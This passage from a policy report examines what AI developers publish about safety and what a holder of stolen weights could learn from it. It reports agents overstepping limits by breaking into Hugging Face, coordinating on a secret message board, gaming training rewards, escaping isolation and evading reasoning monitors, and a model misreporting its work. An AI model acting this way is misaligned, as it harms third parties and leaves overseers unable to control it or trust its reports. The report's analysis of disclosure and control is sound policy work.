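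The timing also raises doubts about how thorough the changes are. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so a company that removed hacking material from the training data for a November release probably started before the October draft. It may have acted on earlier signals from officials or on its own judgment. A company that reacted to the draft would have had time only to suppress the model's hacking ability after training, which attackers can undo quickly. Ding and Anderson don't say which method each company used, and nobody has published an independent test of the results.

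The companies would comply quickly because it is in their commercial interest. If China bans the export of models that can attack infrastructure, a company that weakens its model can keep selling it abroad. Withholding the weights, as Alibaba did, also means customers can run the full model only through Alibaba. The companies had their reputations to consider too, since the security firm CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

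The most likely explanation combines these causes. Research had already produced a method, the government gave companies a reason to use it, and access to foreign markets made it worthwhile. DeepSeek, which Bloomberg doesn't name among the companies, provides a partial test of this explanation. In September it was advertising its hacking scores with no safeguard beyond an appeal for responsible use, although the research on removing dangerous knowledge had been public for a year.

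Western accounts of failures may also reach Chinese companies through their government. On 30 September Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote in *Study Times*, a newspaper for Communist Party officials, that nobody should deploy artificial superintelligence until its safety has been scientifically confirmed. Colville reports that Zeng pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's trouble controlling their agents, so those companies' incident reports were useful in China for a policy argument. It is unknown whether Zeng's readers influenced the October draft, and other officials oppose restraint. In July Xi Jinping urged developers to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China, though he warned in the same speech about the pace of AI.

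A commercial holder of a stolen model might therefore adopt misuse safeguards if its government required them. A military holder probably would not, because the draft restricts only exports, and Charles Li of the security firm TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly regards hacking abilities as strategic assets.

### What Western developers take from China

Western safety research uses Chinese work, mostly models and training algorithms. Anthropic's researchers tested their automatically discovered fixes on models from Z.AI and Alibaba, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. Neither project used a Chinese method for making a model safe.

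These tools are useful for studying how models cheat. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times and rewards each answer according to how its score compares with the group's average. To study how a model learns to cheat, the researchers gave the same maximum reward for tricking the grader as for solving a programming problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) used Z.AI's GLM-5 to judge whether another model had cheated.

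Chinese reports of failures may be more valuable to Western developers than any of these tools. Alibaba's comparison covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as well as its own, so both companies can check its results against their own tests. DeepSeek's list of the ways its agents got round restrictions is useful to anyone who runs the same public benchmarks, because their agents may find the same gaps. DeepSeek asked benchmark designers to prioritise detecting such behaviour, and warned that the standard tools for isolating agents become easier to exploit as models improve.

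## What AI developers publish about safety and how far it fits the case

A rival can adopt a safety finding only if some developer has published it. A developer that presumed its weights were stolen would warn about faults in its unreleased models as soon as it found them, because the thief may have taken those models. It would also describe its fixes in enough detail for outsiders to apply them. American developers sometimes publish fixes in that much detail, but they seldom warn early about unreleased models.

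### What the companies write about

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers checked the companies' websites by hand, searched a public archive for papers whose first author worked at one of the three, and put each paper in a single category. The last column below is this report's own judgment of what each subject offers someone who holds a stolen model.

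| Subject | Papers | Use to someone with a stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 31 | Little for a commercial copy, which has already had such training, but more for the holder's next model |
| Interpretability | 19 | Ways to inspect the copy from the inside |
| Robustness | 10 | Fixes for the copy, if the holder can retrain it |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | A measure of what the copy could do in an accident |
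| Power-seeking | 3 | Warnings about a fault that could harm people outside the thief's organisation |
| Honesty | 3 | Ways to tell whether the copy reports its work truthfully |
| Safety by design | 2 | Ideas for a new model only |
| Unlearning, or removing dangerous abilities | 2 | A safeguard that a hostile holder can undo |
| Models made to misbehave for study | 1 | Practice in recognising the same faults |
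| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Would help a holder that runs many copies together |
| Controlling a model that may be misaligned | 0 | Would help a holder use the copy without trusting or retraining it |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. None of the papers cover control or how AI systems interact, which are among the subjects a thief would need most. Someone who doubts a stolen model and can't retrain it has to limit what it can do, and control research studies how to do that. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 worked together. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would not become much more interested in studying how AI systems interact.

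The count is a rough guide because it leaves out unpublished research and anything a company shared in another form, such as a blog post or an incident report. Delaney and colleagues also had to correct an earlier version after problems in their code excluded relevant papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) later compared company and university papers, using OpenAI's o3-mini to help decide which ones concerned safety and reliability. It found that a handful of rich companies did much of this research and had a disproportionate influence on the field. If those companies keep a finding to themselves, a rival may have trouble getting it elsewhere.

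Anthropic publishes some of its methods in usable detail. Its researchers released the code for the agents that search for training fixes, and the company explained how it builds its filters but withheld the details that would most help attackers. OpenAI has recently said much more about its models' failures than about the training it uses to fix them.

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025. The Financial Times first reported the change, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and several rounds of approval, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Former researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed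 worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, Sherwood News reported in *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

If the embargo covers warnings about faults, it would make them much less useful to a thief. A rival that would have found a fault on its own after six months gains nothing from a warning that arrives six months late. The research on OpenAI's models may be a greater loss, because a competitor's tests can uncover faults that the model's own developer has missed.

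Delaney and colleagues list several reasons a company might keep safety research to itself. Publishing it might make a competitor's models more capable, give a foreign government information that affects national security, or show attackers which defenses they have to get past. Writing a paper also takes work. A rival with stolen weights could be a competitor, an arm of a foreign government and an attacker at once, so a company that followed this list would publish less after a theft.

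Meta is a different case because it has released the weights of many of its models, including the Llama series. The safety tools it publishes for Llama are therefore already designed for people who hold the weights, as a thief would. One of them, Llama Guard, is a filter that checks requests and answers. Meta has released the filter's weights too, so a thief could use it with a model stolen from another company.

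### Reports that wait for the release

Companies usually publish system cards when they release a model, but some have been late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, a shorter report of the same kind. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published one a week later. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that 60 lawmakers made the accusation in August over the delay. OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card the following month.

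A customer can wait for a model's system card before using the model, but someone who stole it before release may already be running it, as the developer's own staff usually are. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses the system card for two new OpenAI models that the company had already been using internally under various controls. OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted what both models refuse after tests showed that they had become easier to jailbreak. A thief who copied either model before that adjustment would have the version that is easier to jailbreak, and would have learned of the problem only when the card came out.

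OpenAI sometimes discloses what a model can do before releasing it. On 7 August 2026, about four weeks before the release of GPT-6 Astra, it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is a level in the company's Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets its precautions for each model. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself.

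Such an announcement does little for someone who already has the model, because hacking ability is easy to measure and the thief would soon discover it. But it could tell a spy agency which model is worth stealing. Warnings about Astra's behaviour would have been more useful to a thief, and OpenAI published those with the release. Its safety overview said that Astra could evade the programs that read its chain of thought (the notes a model writes to itself while working on a problem). The evidence came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade them, and in general Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Someone holding the weights could conclude that they should monitor what the model does as well as what it writes.

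Shortly before the release, OpenAI also described its work on later versions of Astra. It had delayed some of their larger training runs while it set stricter requirements for its training systems, and it restarted the largest run on 28 August. A thief who had taken one of those versions would learn from this description that OpenAI was worried about the training environment, but not how that version behaved.

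Anthropic has come closer to early disclosure. It held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding software flaws, and released a version under tighter restrictions in June, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*. The public still learned that the early version had escaped from an isolated system. This was in effect a warning about an unfinished model that a thief could have taken. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, but did not name them.

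### The model that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI has published far more about one group of internal models. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had reported a break-in five days earlier without knowing who was responsible. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a 91-page analysis with Redwood Research, according to Fortune (2026).

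OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model that it never meant to release. The model is about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. A third model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training, did not attack Hugging Face, but it found a signing key that other agents had left in a package service at OpenAI and used it to regain administrator access there.

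Someone with a copy of the research model could learn a lot from the report. OpenAI found that the agents, which were taking the attack-writing test ExploitGym, were most likely to misbehave on tasks they couldn't do. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their secret message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The holder could apply these findings immediately by limiting how long the copy works and removing tasks it has no legitimate way to finish.

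OpenAI traced these habits to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files to the place where the original was stored, copied the original, and earned a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for that, so the agent gained full control of its machine and changed the time directly. Attempts to probe surrounding systems became more common during one of the research model's training runs. The share of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing on data they weren't allowed to share, rose sharply. A thief who continues training the copy with rewards should look for loopholes like these first, or the copy may get worse.

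The report also describes protections that don't require retraining. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running its models with the instructions and software from Codex, its programming tool, could cut their tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1% of what it had been. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs that OpenAI checked. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A thief would have to build its own versions of these protections, since they run outside the model. The report explains the purpose of the Codex instructions but does not include them. The figures are OpenAI's own, produced after the attack, and the company had an interest in showing that its customers were safe.

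The report is much vaguer about training the fault away. OpenAI says it will train models to be more honest about their actions, add material on safety early in training, and use more reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour. It doesn't say how much data this takes, how the rewards work or how well any of it has worked. An engineer could not reproduce these methods from the descriptions. The report therefore helps a holder of the weights contain the model much more than repair it.

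The warning also came late. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI first told the public about the attack eight weeks later, and took another five weeks to explain how the behaviour had developed. The delay was partly because managers responsible for incidents didn't grasp the message board's significance until after the attack. Even a developer that presumes its weights have been stolen can't warn others about behaviour whose significance it hasn't yet recognised.

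METR and Redwood could not fill all the gaps because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier training and the third model's actions on 19 July. A holder must therefore rely on OpenAI's account of the causes.

OpenAI locked down the research model's weights in July and stopped running it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has since deactivated it without naming it publicly. If someone had already copied the model, they may now be the only one using it. OpenAI has no customers for this model and no service that attackers could reach through it, so it could describe the model's faults in more detail at little risk to itself. It should still be careful explaining how it made the model so persistent, because a rival might use that to improve its own agents.

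A thief may not know that the report is about its copy, because OpenAI hasn't named the model. OpenAI could solve this by publishing a fingerprint of the model's weights file, a short code that anyone with the file can calculate but that reveals nothing about its contents. A thief could then check for a match in private. Publishing the fingerprint would also show that OpenAI considers theft possible, which the company may not want to do.

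### Two companies test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. They looked for sycophancy, self-preservation attempts, whistleblowing and willingness to help with misuse. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than expected to comply with clearly harmful requests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted misuse better but could still invent facts, according to VentureBeat.

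A competitor selling a stolen GPT-4.1 under another name would learn from the published results that the model needs a filter around it. A criminal would learn that its refusals are weak, but anyone can find that out by asking it a few harmful questions. The results about sycophancy and self-preservation are probably more useful to someone careful who has the weights, because those faults take longer to notice.

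All six models were already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out. Someone who had stolen GPT-5 would have learned only about flaws in earlier models. The exercise could help when theft is presumed if companies extended it to unreleased models, but each would then have to give a competitor access to its most valuable work. Companies might find it easier to give that access to independent testers.

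The exercise does show that companies will publish weaknesses in a competitor's model when both agree to it. Four months earlier, DeepMind was reportedly holding back research of that kind. The companies in the exercise may have been willing to publish because they agreed to do so on the same day, with each accepting some embarrassment in exchange for the other's.

### A model that OpenAI shelved

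OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model did not always report accurately what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had performed worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Journal did not name the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

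Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* gives a possible clue to the cause. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks and less prone to stopping early, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". It would also turn to outside tools and services even when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it work through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

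GPT-6.1 Astra would be an attractive target for a thief because it was nearly ready for customers and better than its predecessor at complex work. A thief in a hurry might consider its tendency to continue without permission a minor drawback.

Someone holding a copy could learn from the press reports to check the model's work against independent records instead of accepting its own account, and to give it only the access each task requires. Both precautions are sensible with any agent, but the reports are a reason to insist on them with this one. The reports don't cover how often the model misreported its work, on which kinds of task, or whether clearer instructions helped. A holder would have to run its own tests to find this out before deciding whether the model was safe enough for a particular job.

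OpenAI's announcement was still earlier than most, because it came before any release. But system cards normally accompany releases, so a model that fails its safety tests may never get one, even though its faults are presumably worse than those of a model that passes and gets a long report. A developer that presumes theft has more reason to report on the rejected model, because leaving a rival without a warning about it is more dangerous.

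The system card for the next version offers indirect help. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles GPT-6.1's inaccurate reporting, so someone holding GPT-6.1's weights might reasonably guess that the whole family has the fault and study the later card for clues. However, the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much worse GPT-6.1 was.

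### Why companies publish

Delaney and colleagues identify three incentives for companies to do safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and more useful products. These incentives and the habits of scientists explain most of what the companies publish, so there is no need to assume that the companies had someone stealing their model weights in mind.

There is so much work on human feedback because it makes products more useful. A good reputation helps companies attract staff and customers, and protecting it can lead them either to publish or to withhold results. A laboratory that wants to be known as careful will publish its tests, but DeepMind reportedly withheld results that made Google look weak. Scientists also expect to publish, and many choose employers partly on that basis. DeepMind had a long tradition of open research before it tightened its rules.

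Outside pressure played a part in OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package service among the evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. But it didn't have to explain how its training had encouraged the behaviour, because nobody outside the company could have discovered that. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing the report "in the spirit of sharing lessons that may help the broader AI industry". That comes close to giving rivals' safety as a reason, since other developers train agents in similar ways and could have similar accidents. The report doesn't discuss what a holder of a stolen copy would need to know. It mentions moving the weights to restricted storage and changing their encryption keys, but only as security measures.

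A developer that did publish safety methods for a thief's benefit might not admit it, because doing so could alarm customers and investors and might alert the thief that the developer suspected a theft. Stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of motive. The timing and level of detail of publications are better evidence, and both suggest that companies write mostly for customers, regulators and other researchers.

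Laws now require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report before or when they deploy a new one. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state keeps the incident reports and summaries out of its public records. Companies may remove details from what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

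The European Union's AI Act has a similar structure. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and require developers of the most powerful ones to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying the Act also send the Office a detailed safety report on each such model they put on the market. The public may get only a summary.

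These laws make it harder for a company to release a model without a model card, as Google did in 2025. They give much less help to someone holding a stolen internal model, because developers only have to inform the public once they deploy a model, and information about internal models goes to officials. A government office that receives this information could ask the developer whether anyone outside might hold the model, and whether a public warning would do more good than harm. Neither law requires the developer to answer those questions before it decides what to publish.

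### Sharing that leaves rivals out

American companies also share safety information privately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. Members can share details that would be dangerous to publish, such as a working jailbreak that affects several companies' models.

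The companies extended this cooperation to distillation in 2026. On 6 April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would share information through the Forum about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington research institute that favours a tough policy towards China. The companies planned to detect such attempts and report on them publicly. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) called the collaboration unusual and reported that Chinese state media took it as a sign of American anxiety about China's progress.

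Competition law limits what even these companies can tell each other. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law, except when the shared information reveals business details or affects prices. FDD argues that companies fighting distillation may have to exchange a lot of data about their users, which could fall under that exception. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a government-backed centre for sharing information about AI threats, but in February 2026 a senior official at CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, said there was no timetable for setting it up.

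The exchange on distillation could help a developer detect theft. If a known distiller suddenly stopped querying one company's model but kept querying its competitors', that company might suspect that the distiller had obtained the weights and no longer needed the answers. The evidence would be weak, because the distiller might have found better ways to hide or lost interest in that model. But a single company sees only its own traffic, so it could not make this comparison alone. The comparison would help the developer estimate the chance that a rival is running its model, which the decision to publish depends on.

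Private sharing can reduce the damage a stolen copy does to others, though it can't repair the copy itself, because the thief doesn't receive the advice. Hugging Face had to work out for itself how the agents were moving through its systems. If OpenAI suspected that someone had stolen the research model, it could privately tell companies that store other people's data which credentials the agents look for and how they hide their messages. Those companies could then recognise an attack by the stolen copy sooner, without the attackers seeing the warning.
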